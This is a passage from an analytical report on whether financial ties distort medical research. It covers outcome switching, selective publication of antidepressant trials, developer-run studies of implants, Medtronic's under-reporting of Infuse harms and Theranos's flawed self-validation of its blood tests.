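Switched outcomes could be detected only in the 103 trials that had registered a clear outcome in time. Investigators switched outcomes in 19 of the 81 trials with ties (23%) and 8 of the 22 without (36%). The switches by investigators with ties look more self-serving, since 12 of the 19 favoured a significant result, compared with 2 of the 8 by investigators without ties, but these numbers are too small to rely on. Even if all 12 trials would have been unfavourable without the switch, the favourable share among trials with ties would fall only from 78% to about 68%, still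 well above the 53% among trials without ties.

Switching could be more common in the 89 trials that Jones and colleagues couldn't check. Those 89 included two-thirds of the trials without ties and just over a third of those with ties, so hidden switching might well have done more to make the trials without ties look good.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* found no clear link between switching and authors' conflicts of interest (odds ratio 1.22, interval 0.41 to 3.65), and much less switching in trials with for-profit funding (0.22, interval 0.07 to 0.74). But in registered diabetes trials, *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that company funding was associated with more changes to the main outcome (1.76, interval 1.31 to 2.36). Those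 changes were made in the public registry, so a company that made them may be more open than a researcher who switches the outcome in the paper without updating the registry.

Jones and colleagues also found that 35% of trials with ties had at least 500 patients, compared with 10% of those without, and that 87% of trials with ties received company money, compared with 34% of those without. They suggest that a tie may partly indicate a different kind of trial, often one a company runs to satisfy a regulator.

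### Dropping weak drugs before the last phase

Companies can raise their success rate without manipulating results by abandoning drugs that do badly in early trials. Suppose that 40 of 100 drugs have significant phase 2 results, and that companies take half of those drugs but only a quarter of the other 60 into phase 3. If every drug then repeats its phase 2 result, 20 of the 35 phase 3 results will be significant, which is 57%, up from 40% in phase 2.

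In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) measured how much of the real increase this explains. They collected 12,621 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,977 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry. In company trials, 45.7% of phase 2 results and 70.6% of phase 3 results were significant. In trials run by universities, government agencies and other non-industry sponsors, the share was about 35% in both phases.

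Adda and colleagues first looked for results that only just reached significance. If researchers often adjusted near misses to make them significant, p-values would cluster just below 0.05. *Examination of CIs in health and medical journals from 1976 to 2019* describes an implausible excess of such values among published results. Adda and colleagues found no such excess in the registry, which suggests that companies don't routinely manipulate individual results before reporting them there.

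They then matched phase 2 trials to later phase 3 trials of the same drug for the same condition, and estimated how much a better phase 2 result raised the chance of moving to phase 3. They used this estimate to calculate the share of significant results to expect in phase 3 when weak drugs are dropped.

| | Ten largest companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in significant results from phase 2 to phase 3 | 21.9 points | 25.8 points |
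| Explained by dropping weaker drugs | 18.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Unexplained | 3.4 points | 18.4 points |

The unexplained part for the largest companies is small enough to be due to chance. The other companies were less selective, continuing after many weak phase 2 results, yet their phase 3 results were excellent. The frequency of their phase 3 results also jumped at the significance threshold and stayed high beyond it. Adda and colleagues think this suggests that some of these companies concealed nonsignificant results.

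That may be right, but the calculation assumes that a drug does about as well in phase 3 as in a similar phase 2 trial. Phase 3 trials usually have more patients, so a drug that works should reach significance more easily. The larger size should help large companies too, but it would help the others more if their phase 2 trials were especially small.

The result for smaller companies is relevant to equity because a single trial can determine whether such a company succeeds or fails, and with it the founders' wealth. However, Adda and colleagues counted every company outside the top ten by revenue as small, including some very large businesses, and they had no data on who owned shares.

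### The same trials in FDA files and in journals

A company seeking FDA approval for a drug must give the agency the results of all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials, including the failures, but it doesn't have to publish them in a journal. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the medical literature.

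The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' average benefit looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

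Both percentages describe the same trials, so neither better products nor different kinds of trial can explain the gap. It comes from which results in the FDA's files were published and how they were reported. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how much of it was due to companies and authors withholding results and how much to journals rejecting dull papers, though the 11 recast trials are hard to blame on journals alone. The comparison also doesn't show how often researchers with no stake do the same thing. Oostrom's analysis did compare funders, and it found that unpublished trials account for a substantial part of the effect of company involvement.

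Reporting has improved since. In 2022, Turner and colleagues found that 7 of 15 negative trials (47%) of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013 were reported as negative, up from 11% for the older drugs. The average benefit was exaggerated by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. Five of the other eight negative trials tested one drug, vilazodone.

### Do authors with ties bury bad results?

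Saldanha, Scherer and colleagues (2016), in *Dependability of results in conference abstracts of randomized controlled trials in ophthalmology*, followed 513 abstracts presented between 2001 and 2004 and found that 230 (45%) had led to a journal article by late 2013. They knew each author's interests for 400 of the abstracts.

Abstracts whose first author declared a conflict of interest were 1.31 times as likely to be published (interval 1.04 to 1.64). If these authors were hiding failures, the ratio should be high for significant results and below 1 for nonsignificant ones. It was 1.22 for significant results and 1.13 for nonsignificant ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These abstracts may be published more often simply because company support pays for the time it takes to write an article.

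This is weak evidence against the idea that investigators with ties hide bad results. More than half of the abstracts didn't report whether the main result was significant, and a trial that someone wanted to hide might never have reached the conference. It also provides almost no evidence about equity, because only 4 of the 400 first authors declared a personal financial interest and 8 a patent, while 75 declared financial support.

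### One product, tested by its developers and by others

Some orthopaedic implants allow something closer to the comparison needed, because both the surgeons who developed them and other surgeons have published results. In *Outcome and reproducibility of data concerning the Oxford unicompartmental knee arthroplasty*, Labek, Sekyra and colleagues (2011) compared such results for an implant that replaces half of the knee joint. They counted revisions, which are repeat operations on the implant, for every 100 years that patients had lived with the implant. A rate of 1 means that about 10% of patients need a revision within ten years.

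| Source | Revisions per 100 implant-years |
|---|---|
| Seven studies from the developers' hospital | 0.45 |
| Thirteen independent studies | 1.22 |
| Annual reports of three national registers | 1.96 |

The developers' rate was 2.7 times lower than the independent one and 4.4 times lower than the registers'. Everyone used the same implant, so a better product can't explain the difference, but the developers may have been better at putting it in or at choosing patients. Labek and colleagues point out that the best hospitals in Sweden and Denmark beat their national averages by a factor of two to three at most. Skill and selection could account for the gap with other studies, then, but probably not all of the gap with the registers. *Outcome of the cementless Taperloc stem* (Labek, Frischhut and colleagues, 2011) found an even larger gap for a hip implant, whose developers' hospital published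 revision rates 5.5 times lower than the average.

The pattern does not hold in newer work. In *Similar revision rates in clinical studies and arthroplasty registers and no bias for developer publications*, Hauer, Bernhardt and colleagues (2020) examined 48 groups of patients with partial knee implants. The median revision rate was 1.00 in studies linked to a developer and 1.11 in independent ones. For the main version of the Oxford implant, the linked studies had the higher rate, 1.16 compared with 0.80. Hauer and colleagues called a difference significant only if it was at least threefold, so even Labek's 2.7 would not have counted, but this hardly matters here because the linked studies had no clear advantage. Hauer and colleagues also left out older implants and repeat reports on the same patients, and counted studies by paid consultants as linked. The early papers from Oxford may have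 been exceptional, or other surgeons may since have matched their results.

Neither group of researchers analyzed developers who would profit from an implant separately from those who wouldn't, so these results are about inventors, not shareholders. Drugs would make a clearer test than implants, because a pill's effect doesn't depend on who gives it.

*The Impact of Drug Trials With Financial Conflict of Interests on the Meta-analyses* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2021) recalculated Cochrane meta-analyses after removing every drug trial with company funding or an author with financial ties. Five conclusions on effectiveness changed, about 13% of the total. Four of those went from significant to nonsignificant, which often happens when an analysis includes fewer patients, whether or not the removed trials were biased. Removing trials because of authors' ties alone changed one conclusion out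 of nine.

### Which explanation fits funding, and which fits equity

The evidence that financial stakes distort trials is strongest for company funding. The antidepressant files show selective publication, and Oostrom found that the same drug looked better against the same rival when its maker was involved, which better products can't explain. But much of the companies' high success rate in late trials has a legitimate explanation. For the ten largest companies, nearly all of the increase in success rate between phases seems to come from dropping drugs that did badly.

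Differences between the trials seem to be the leading explanation for the existing figures on equity. Nearly all of Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado's trials with declared stock had only company funding, so they probably share whatever advantages and biases come with a company's involvement. Influence is plausible when the investigator is an academic founder, who has a large incentive and makes many of the decisions. Nobody has tested that explanation against the possibility that founders are good judges of their own inventions.

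Large trials offer a way to find out, because they often run at dozens of hospitals under a single protocol, and some of the local investigators may own equity while others don't. If the drug looks better at the shareholders' hospitals, the reason can't be a better product or a weaker comparator. Independent assessors who don't know the treatment or the hospital could then reassess the heart attacks and side effects from the original records. If the gap disappears, the shareholders' judgement produced it, but if it remains, their patients or their care must have been different. The FDA is well placed to start, since companies send it investigators' financial disclosures along with the trial data.

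Such a study would have to pool many trials. If equity exaggerated a drug's benefit by 10% (a ratio of odds ratios of 0.90), detecting this reliably would take about 11,000 heart attacks, even if investigators with shares enrolled half the patients. The study would still miss any bias in decisions that apply to every hospital, such as which comparator to use and whether to publish. To detect that, researchers would also need to compare separate trials of the same product led by shareholders and non-shareholders, including patient data from the unpublished trials.

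Even then, shareholders might differ from other investigators in their enthusiasm for the product as well as in their financial stake. Rules that force investigators to sell their shares could help separate the two. Penn's 2003 ban, for example, presumably left its investigators' beliefs about the products unchanged. If results for the same products became less favourable after such bans, but not at universities without one, the shares would be the likely cause of the difference.

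## What did surgeons paid by Medtronic leave out of the Infuse trials?

Between 2002 and 2009, surgeons testing Infuse, Medtronic's bone-growth product, published 13 papers that attributed no complications to it. FDA files and later studies showed many harms, some life-threatening. Medtronic paid the surgeons mainly in royalties and consulting fees, not equity. Its staff also helped write many of the papers, so it is hard to tell how much the payments mattered.

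### Why hip pain mattered

Spinal fusion joins two vertebrae with new bone to steady a painful back. Traditionally, the surgeon takes bone from the top of the patient's pelvis and packs it between or beside the vertebrae. Medtronic's Infuse replaces that bone with rhBMP-2, an engineered version of a human protein that makes bone grow. *Formulation, Delivery and Stability of Bone Morphogenetic Proteins for Effective Bone Regeneration* describes how the surgeon dissolves the powdered protein and soaks it into a collagen sponge. The sponge can't bear weight, so it goes inside a support such as a titanium cage, which Medtronic also made.

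Taking bone from the hip leaves a second wound, and some patients still feel pain there long after the operation. Avoiding that pain was the best argument for Infuse if the protein fused vertebrae only about as well as hip bone did. In a 2001 email to one of the surgeons, a Medtronic marketing executive advised putting the absence of hip pain "front and center" so that "equivalent" results would not disappoint readers. But avoiding hip pain is an advantage only if the protein doesn't cause comparable harm.

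The FDA approved Infuse in 2002 for one type of lower-back operation. Doctors may use an approved product in other ways, and many soon did, including in the neck. Richter (2011), in *Common spinal fusion product shown to be harmful in bold review*, reports that the protein in Infuse was used in about 1% of American spinal fusions in 2002 and in between 30% and 50% in 2007.

### How the surgeons' royalties compare with shares

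Ethical Doctor's *Medtronic Documents Spur New Questions*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that from 1996 to 2010 Medtronic paid four of the papers' authors between $22 million and $34 million each. Medtronic also paid nearly $65 million to a company connected to two others, John Dimar and Steven Glassman, who said they shared the money with three more surgeons. Another 27 authors received between a few hundred dollars and $6.4 million.

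Like equity, a royalty pays more when the product succeeds, but it depends on the sales of one product rather than the value of the whole company. At a company as large as Medtronic, that can make a royalty the stronger incentive. Infuse brought in up to $800 million a year at its peak, about 5% of the $16.2 billion in annual revenue that Twin Cities Business' *Senate Committee* reported for Medtronic in 2012. If Infuse had failed completely, a surgeon with $1 million of Medtronic stock might have lost roughly $50,000, while one with a 4% royalty on a device that sold $50 million a year for use with Infuse could have lost $2 million every year.

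Royalties also pay out more slowly than shares. Scheffer Tseng and relatives could sell their shares in the eye ointment company before later research showed that the ointment didn't work. A surgeon earns royalties only while hospitals keep buying the product, so he has more to lose if harms emerge later. That gave the Infuse surgeons some reason to be candid, but probably not much, because nine years passed between the product's approval and the first thorough challenge to the papers.

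Most of the royalties seem to have been for other inventions. Thomas Zdeblick, a surgeon at the University of Wisconsin, said his $34 million was for spinal implants he had designed, and that he received no royalties for Infuse itself. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *In The Spine Journal, Specialists Repudiate Medtronic Research* quotes him denying any "direct financial interest in the success of Infuse or Medtronic". But some of his royalties were for a device that holds Infuse in the spine, so he could earn more when surgeons used Infuse.

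Dimar and Glassman's company received $9.7 million in 2007 for a system of rods, hooks and screws. That year Dimar and Glassman published a trial in which they used the system with Amplify, a higher-dose version of the protein. The paper's disclosure stated that no benefits would come from a commercial party "related directly or indirectly to the subject of this manuscript".

A royalty on a screw unrelated to Infuse doesn't depend on the result of an Infuse trial, but it still gives the inventor a reason to stay on good terms with the company that sells the screw. This incentive is closer to that of a consultant who hopes for another contract than to that of a founder with shares, and it is much harder to quantify.

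### The 2011 review

*A critical review of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 trials* (Carragee, Hurwitz and Weiner, 2011) compared the 13 papers with FDA summaries, follow-up publications and databases of patients. The papers reported no adverse events associated with the protein in the 780 patients who received it. The review estimated the true rate at 10% to 50%, depending on the operation.

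| Operation | Harms linked to the protein |
|---|---|
| Neck, from the front | About 40% greater risk of early adverse events, some life-threatening |
| Lower back, from the front | Implants that moved or sank into the bone, infection, urinary and genital problems |
| Lower back, from behind, with the protein between the vertebrae | Inflamed nerve roots, bone growing in the wrong place, bone loss |
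| Lower back, with the protein beside the vertebrae | Early back and leg pain in 15% to 20% of patients; more cancers at higher doses |

The genital problems included retrograde ejaculation, in which semen enters the bladder and the man may become infertile. In the neck, the main danger was swelling. In 2008, the FDA warned against using the protein there after reports that patients had trouble swallowing, speaking or breathing.

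Newspapers mostly repeated the review's conclusion that the risk was 10 to 50 times the original estimates. That multiple is of limited use because the original estimate was zero, so the result depends on which rate is substituted for it. A rate of 10% to 50% is 10 to 50 times 1%, but 20 to 100 times 0.5%, the upper limit Carragee and colleagues calculated from the papers.

Eugene Carragee, a surgeon at Stanford, edited The Spine Journal, which published the review and devoted an issue to the subject. The trade publication Orthopedics This Week accused the journal of advocacy. It pointed out that the review had put "none reported" beside a 2006 paper by Dimar and colleagues, although that paper contained a table of complications with a column for the protein. Carragee replied that the review had said only that Dimar and colleagues did not attribute any complication to the protein.

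Carragee's reply is consistent with the heading of the review's table, which refers to adverse events "because of" the protein. But "none reported" was bound to mislead people, since authors can list every complication while maintaining that the protein caused none.

Orthopedics This Week also complained that the review, in discussing an early trial by Scott Boden, left out patients who received the protein without metal hardware and whose leg pain improved. It further objected that the review counted every payment to the authors over 15 years, though most were made after the trials. Both complaints seem fair. A surgeon paid in 2009 didn't yet have that money in 2002, although one developing other products with Medtronic might well have expected future income.

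Zdeblick defended the original papers more directly. MedPage Today's *BMP-2 Dispute Turns Nasty* quotes him as saying that the differences in retrograde ejaculation and many other adverse events were not statistically significant, and "therefore not in the initial report". This is a poor reason to omit a harm. Suppose six of 70 men who receive the protein develop retrograde ejaculation, compared with one of 70 who receive hip bone. The usual test for such small numbers gives a p-value of about 0.12, so a sixfold difference would go unreported. A surgeon deciding whether to operate on a man who wants children would want to know those numbers.

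### What Medtronic's emails showed

The review prompted an inquiry by the Senate Finance Committee, and Medtronic gave the committee more than 5,000 documents. The committee's *Baucus-Grassley Investigation into Medtronic Reveals Manipulated Studies, Close Financial Ties with Researchers* announced the results in October 2012. Medtronic had paid physician authors about $210 million from November 1996 to December 2010. Its employees had edited the papers and written parts of some of them, and the papers did not disclose this. The Star Tribune's *Medtronic's pull influenced Infuse articles, report finds* (2012) reported that the company had helped to write, edit or shape at least 11 papers.

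In June 2004, a marketing executive recommended leaving the full list of adverse events out of a paper on Infuse. The paper appeared in the Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery the next year without a table of these events. Carragee considered the omission serious because the events included inflammation, nerve problems and weakened bone, and reporting them could have warned surgeons of what might happen in the neck.

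Medtronic's marketing staff wanted more detail about the harms of taking bone from the hip, the alternative to Infuse. *When the Marketing Tail Wags the Research Dog* (2012), a blog post on the committee's report, describes a draft that said patients' hip pain had resolved within 12 months. Neil Beals, who managed marketing for Infuse, asked in a comment whether some patients didn't still have pain. The published paper stated that some still had pain after 24 months. Beals's comment may have corrected a mistake, but the company's staff also advised saying less about the harms of the protein in Infuse.

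Medtronic employees also drafted replies to journals' peer reviewers. Reviewers of one paper had complained that it was biased towards the product. According to the Senate staff, a reply drafted at least partly by Medtronic described three of the four authors as "independent reviewers of all the data". By the end of that year, Medtronic had paid $7.8 million to one of those three and $722,000 to another.

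The blog post also raised the possibility that Medtronic's conduct was not so bad, if a few emails were the worst that investigators could find for a report that ran to more than 2,300 pages with its exhibits. But even a few such emails matter when they concern how harms were reported in some of the main papers on a product.

Medtronic said it "vigorously disagrees" that it improperly influenced or wrote any of the papers or meant to under-report adverse events. It called the committee's account of the payments misleading, saying the "vast majority" were for surgeons' intellectual property. It also said it had reported the potential adverse events to the FDA and that the approved label listed the risks. That May, federal prosecutors had closed an investigation of Infuse after finding no wrongdoing.

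This reply's strongest point is about the FDA. Carragee and colleagues took some of their evidence from FDA summaries, so Medtronic had not kept all the harms secret. But surgeons who wanted to use the protein in other operations relied on journals, where the accounts were much more reassuring.

### Two teams reanalyse the patients' data

In August 2011, Medtronic agreed to give its data to the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, which arranges for outsiders to analyse companies' trials. Yale chose two teams, one at the University of York in England and the other at Oregon Health & Science University. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) reports that each team received internal company reports and the records of 2,091 patients in 17 trials, of whom 1,077 had been given the protein. The teams didn't discuss their methods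 with each other, and they sent any questions for Medtronic through Yale.

Medtronic paid for the work with a $2.5 million grant to Yale, and a Medtronic representative commented on the draft reports. Low and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the project, write that the funders had no financial interest in the product, which is true of Yale but not of Medtronic, the source of the money. The arrangement seems to have protected the teams well enough, since neither team's conclusions favored the company.

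Both teams published in June 2013. The table shows their findings for the protein compared with hip bone, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at two years | 12% more likely (2% to 23%) | No significant difference |
| Later pain | Slightly less, but too little to matter to patients | Less after operations from the front; no lasting difference with the protein beside the vertebrae |
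| Other harms | More back and leg pain soon after surgery | More wound problems and trouble swallowing after neck surgery |
| Cancer, risk ratio at two years | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer, risk ratio at up to four years | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

York and Oregon disagree less about fusion than they appear to, because York combined all the operations while Oregon analysed each type separately. Oregon estimated 5% more fusions in operations from the front and 16% more when surgeons placed the protein beside the vertebrae. York's estimate of 12% falls between the two. Oregon's separate groups were too small for a difference of that size to reach statistical significance.

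The cancer results are harder to interpret because few patients developed cancer, and they had many different types. Oregon found a statistically significant increase at two years, but neither team found one at four years. The four-year figures are compatible with both a doubled risk and no added risk. York called the evidence inconclusive, and Oregon advised caution about its own result.

The York team's *Reporting of industry funded study outcome data* (Rodgers, Brown and colleagues, 2013) also found that journal articles had reported only 533 of the 2,302 adverse events collected in the published randomised trials (23%), and 122 of 1,108 (11%) in the trials of Infuse itself. A share below 100% is normal, because journals don't print every minor event. But some articles mentioned only "serious", "related" or "unanticipated" events without defining those words, which gave authors wide discretion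 over what to report. Rodgers and colleagues concluded that nobody could properly judge the protein's safety from the published papers.

By contrast, they found that selective publishing had barely changed the results on pain and fusion. But the Oregon team thought the early papers had misrepresented the protein's effectiveness as well as its harms.

The reanalyses therefore support Carragee's central charge, that the papers under-reported harms, but not the most alarming reading of the review's numbers. In the Oregon analysis, between 77% and 93% of lower-back patients had an adverse event within two years, and the rates were similar with the protein and with hip bone. So an adverse event rate of 10% to 50% among people given the protein does not mean that it harmed that many of them. The Oregon analysis also found more retrograde ejaculation and urinary problems with the protein after operations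 from the front, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The Yale project qualified several of the review's conclusions, although Orthopedics This Week had predicted that it could reverse many of them, perhaps most.

### The surgeons' payments and the company's control

The Infuse papers can't show what effect the payments had on their own. Medtronic funded all ten original trials at least in part, and nearly all the papers had authors with financial ties to it. There was no comparable group of Medtronic trials run by surgeons without ties. The size of the payments made no visible difference either, since no paper attributed any harm to the protein, whether its authors had received thousands of dollars or tens of millions.

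The evidence that Medtronic influenced the papers is more direct. In the emails, employees suggested particular changes, some of which appeared in print. The papers left out many adverse events that Rodgers and colleagues found in the company's internal reports.

A later episode involved a study run by Medtronic itself rather than surgeons' papers. Star Tribune's *Medtronic's lost Infuse study, a question of risk* reported that the company had asked doctors to search their patients' files for problems after surgery. The doctors found more than 1,000 adverse events, including four deaths. Medtronic employees shut the study down in spring 2008 without telling the FDA. Medtronic (2016) replied that it had since given the agency a 76-page table of the events, and that nothing in it changed the product's safety profile. That may be correct, because a list of problems after major surgery doesn't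 show what caused them, but Medtronic still decided whether the FDA heard about them in 2008.

But company editing may not explain every omission. Boden said he wrote two early articles without any input from Medtronic staff, while he was receiving consulting fees from the company that he had disclosed to his university. If he is right, at least some authors reached favourable conclusions about safety without the company's help. Payments could have contributed to those conclusions, as could enthusiasm for a promising treatment or a trial too small to reveal rare harms.

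The payments could also explain why other surgeons accepted the company's changes, since a surgeon who earns millions from Medtronic's implants has an obvious reason not to argue with its marketing department about a table. Aspenberg (2011), in *Under-reported complications related to BMP use in spine surgery*, concluded that several of the papers were deliberately deceitful, and also warned that inventors and investigators with millions of dollars at stake can delude themselves. The emails are good evidence that some people chose what to leave out, but they don't show what each surgeon believed about the protein's safety.

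Aspenberg noted that researchers testing the same protein in broken shins seem to have reported unfavourable results meticulously. So it was possible to recognise and report the protein's harms. Finding out whether Medtronic's payments to the surgeons explain the difference in reporting would require comparing who controlled the papers and what the investigators earned in both the shin and spine trials.

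These two explanations call for different remedies. Barring surgeons from testing products that earn them royalties would have removed one reason to go along with Medtronic, but its staff could still have edited the drafts. The ban might also not have covered surgeons whose royalties came from unrelated implants. Giving outsiders the patients' records exposes missing harms regardless of who left them out. Here, the outsiders published their findings 11 years after the FDA approved Infuse. By then, according to Medtronic, surgeons had used it in more than 500,000 patients.

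## What happened when Theranos validated its own blood tests?

Theranos, a private company in California, sold blood tests to the public from 2013 to 2016 after checking their accuracy itself. In 2016 a new laboratory director reviewed the data and concluded that the company's own testing device had apparently never worked properly. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder and chief executive, owned about half of Theranos and had the final say over its laboratory.

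Juries convicted Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, of fraud, whereas nobody faced criminal charges over the Gelsinger trial or the Infuse papers. Theranos is therefore a poor guide to how equity affects an honest investigator, but a better example of what can go wrong when a product's owners control the testing, the data and the testers' jobs.

### How a laboratory validates a test

A laboratory validates a test before offering it to patients. Staff measure accuracy by running the same samples with the new method and an established reference method. They measure precision by running one sample many times and seeing how much the readings vary. A machine that gives 170 every time for a true cholesterol level of 200 is precise but inaccurate.

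Staff also check the sample for anything that could distort the reading. This matters especially for blood from a pricked finger, because its red cells burst and spill their contents more often than those in blood from a vein.

Checks continue once the test is on sale. Before running patients' samples, staff run quality-control samples whose values they already know. Several times a year, an outside organisation sends proficiency samples without revealing their values and grades the laboratory's results. Federal rules require staff to test the proficiency samples the same way as patients' blood.

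### Why Theranos could sell tests the FDA hadn't reviewed

A company that sells testing machines or kits to other laboratories generally needs the FDA's permission. For decades, however, the agency mostly did not regulate laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and uses itself. Theranos used its device only in its own laboratory and treated its tests as laboratory-developed. The FDA cleared only one of them, a herpes test, in July 2015.

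The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates laboratories, requires them to establish the accuracy and precision of the tests they develop. But laboratories do this work themselves and don't have to publish it, and Theranos published almost none of its data. The gap in FDA review remained after the company shut down, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have brought laboratory-developed tests under the agency's review.

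### What Holmes and Balwani stood to lose

Axios' *SEC charges Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes with "massive fraud"* (2018) reported that private investors had valued Theranos at $9 billion. Holmes's half was therefore worth about $4.5 billion on paper. Balwani, who joined in 2009 and became president and chief operating officer, held a stake worth roughly $500 million at its peak. If admitting problems with the device had lowered the company's value by a tenth, Holmes would have lost about $450 million.

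Holmes and Balwani never sold any of their shares, as their lawyers stressed at trial, whereas Scheffer Tseng had sold early. But according to *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the opinion in which a federal appeals court upheld both convictions, Balwani told Holmes in November 2013 that the company had $15 million in cash. It was spending up to $2 million a week, so the cash would have lasted about two months. Theranos was selling shares to new investors at the time, so favourable claims about its tests could keep the company alive even if its owners sold none of their own.

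### Twelve tests on the company's own device

Theranos developed 300 tests for small blood samples while Holmes was there, but ran only 12 of them on its device, the Edison. It ran its other tests on machines from manufacturers such as Siemens. Fortune (2016) reported that only the laboratory in Newark, California, had the company's own devices, while a second laboratory in Arizona used conventional machines and blood from a vein.

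Theranos modified some of the commercial machines to accept blood from a finger. The samples were too small for these machines, so staff diluted them, which magnifies errors. If a sample is diluted fivefold, staff have to multiply the reading by five, which turns an error of 2 units into an error of 10.

Several investors testified that Holmes and Balwani had led them to believe Theranos used only its own devices. During demonstrations, staff showed important visitors a Theranos device that seemed to be testing their blood. The device was running what employees called a "null protocol", while staff secretly ran some of the samples on commercial machines. Holmes testified that she had not disclosed the company's use of modified commercial machines because she wanted to protect trade secrets. That might justify refusing to explain how the modified machines worked, but it does not justify pretending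 to test visitors' blood on a Theranos device.

### Deleted readings and failed checks

Erika Cheung, who joined the laboratory straight from college, testified that the Edison produced several readings for each sample and that staff could delete some of them as outliers. Deleting readings can make a device look much more precise than it is. Suppose it gives six readings of the same sample: 2.1, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 6.1. Their standard deviation is 38% of the average. Without the highest and lowest readings, it falls to 8%.

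Dropping extreme readings can be good practice, but not when people who want the device to pass decide case by case which ones look wrong.

The Edison also often failed the quality-control checks that Cheung ran. Staff didn't use a device on patients after it failed, but Cheung didn't think switching to another solved the problem, because about one check in four was failing across the system. Her reasoning was sound because if devices fail a quarter of their checks more or less at random, most replacements will pass, but passing once is little reason to trust the next result.

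CMS inspectors later found a similar failure rate. Fortune reported that 29% of the checks on the company's devices in October 2014 gave results outside Theranos's own acceptable range, yet the company kept using the devices. Laboratories often set that range at two standard deviations on either side of the expected value, and a sound machine should then fall outside it in only about 5% of checks. BioPharma Dive reported that the failures included tests for prolactin, a hormone, and for prostate-specific antigen, which doctors use to look for prostate cancer.

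Proficiency samples should have exposed such problems. But Mark Pandori, one of Theranos's laboratory directors, testified that staff ran them on other companies' machines, even for tests that Theranos ran on the Edison for patients, so good scores showed only that the other companies' machines worked. Pandori saw large differences when staff ran the same tests on both kinds of machine. Theranos had an excuse, because proficiency schemes often compare laboratories that use the same machine, and no other laboratory had an Edison. But it should then have found another outside check for the Edison instead of substituting a different machine.

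### What happened when staff objected

Employees told Holmes and Balwani about the unreliable results at the time. According to Nguyen, they dismissed the concerns or blamed something other than the device, and pushed staff to move as many tests as possible onto the Edison. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director when Theranos launched its tests in Walgreens pharmacies in 2013, testified that management was unwilling to do proper proficiency testing. He also felt pressured to explain away odd results when doctors and patients complained.

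Holmes's lawyers pointed out that Rosendorff had signed validation reports, and that the law makes the laboratory director responsible for accuracy. That weakens his account somewhat, but he worked for the two people who most wanted the tests on sale, and they could replace him.

When Rosendorff left in late 2014, Theranos replaced him with Sunil Dhawan, Balwani's dermatologist, who testified that he worked there for five to ten hours over the following months. CMS held Dhawan responsible for all the deficiencies it found in the laboratory.

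Cheung and a colleague, Tyler Shultz, also raised concerns with management. Balwani sent Tyler Shultz a scornful reply, even though Shultz's grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the board. Both employees left in April 2014. Lawyers for Theranos later threatened them with legal action, but Cheung still wrote to CMS in September 2015.

### Reports under drug companies' logos

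Theranos began working with pharmaceutical companies in 2008 and 2009 so they could study its technology. A Pfizer representative testified that he found Theranos's answers to technical questions "oblique, deflective, or evasive", and that Pfizer had no meaningful dealings with Theranos after 2008.

Holmes put the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough on favourable reports about the device. In emails to Walgreens, she described the reports as the drug companies' independent validation. Representatives of those companies testified that the companies had not validated the technology or authorised the use of their logos. Holmes admitted adding the logos herself and said she wished she had done it differently.

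Investors who received these reports said it mattered to them that large outside companies had vouched for the device. Besides keeping its validation private, Theranos presented favourable conclusions as the judgement of companies with no stake in it.

### The inspection and the voided results

CMS inspected the Newark laboratory without warning in late 2015. According to KFF Health News' *CMS Report On Theranos Details Lack Of Quality Control*, inspectors found unqualified or poorly trained staff and freezers at the wrong temperature. They also found that the laboratory had reported results of an important blood-clotting test without making sure the test's quality control was acceptable. Fortune (2016) reported that 81 patients received inadequately controlled haematology results in six months.

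CMS concluded that the haematology problems put patients in "immediate jeopardy", which G2 Intelligence defines as failings that had caused serious harm or were likely to do so at any time. Theranos replied that the finding covered one area rather than the whole laboratory, and that the inspection did not reflect the laboratory's current state. Theranos was right about the scope, and the most serious finding concerned clotting tests, which the company ran on commercial machines rather than the Edison.

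In early 2016 Theranos hired Kingshuk Das as laboratory director to respond to CMS. Das reviewed the company's own validation reports, its quality-control data for 2014 and 2015, and the patients' results. His team concluded that every result reported from the Edison might have affected a patient, and he judged the device "unsuitable for clinical use".

Das told Holmes that the devices had apparently never worked. She blamed the laboratory's controls rather than the device, but he found this unconvincing. Theranos then voided every Edison result from those two years. Holmes's lawyers later tried to keep evidence of the voided results out of her trial, arguing that voiding them was a safety measure taken after the event, but the judge found that the company had not acted voluntarily. In July 2016 CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from owning or running a laboratory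 for two years.

### Sixty volunteers and 22 tests

*Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) compared Theranos's results on 22 common blood tests with those of Quest and LabCorp, the two largest American laboratory companies. Sixty healthy adults in Phoenix, Arizona, gave blood from a finger for Theranos and from a vein for the other two. A research institute, a family foundation and the NIH paid for the work.

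Theranos's results fell outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as those of the other two companies. Results differed significantly between the companies on 15 of the 22 tests. Theranos's cholesterol results were not equivalent to the others, and Kidd and colleagues warned that such differences could affect medical decisions.

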